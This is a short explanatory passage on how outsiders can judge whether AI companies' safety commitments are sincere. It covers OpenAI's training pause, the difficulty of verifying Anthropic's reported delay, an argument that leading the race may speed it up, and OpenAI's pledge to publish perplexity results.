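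Actions that require a company to give something up are better evidence of sincerity than essays. OpenAI's pause is some evidence, because it stopped work without knowing whether its rivals would too. But outsiders have trouble checking claims about pauses. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that only Anthropic knew when it had originally planned to train its next model, and that its existing products continued to receive updates. The article accepts that some delay occurred, because Anthropic had mentioned one in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement could have legal consequences.

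Anthropic hopes to lead the industry and so persuade other companies to copy its safety practices. Zvi argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that staying in the lead also encourages Anthropic to build stronger AI faster, so it could make the race worse even if it is sincere.

OpenAI has promised to publish its perplexity results over time. *ChatGPT Turns 4* (Free Press Journal, 2026) notes that doing so could reveal commercially sensitive information. The results would let outsiders see whether OpenAI's models were improving more slowly, if OpenAI included the models it uses only internally and let someone independent check the results.
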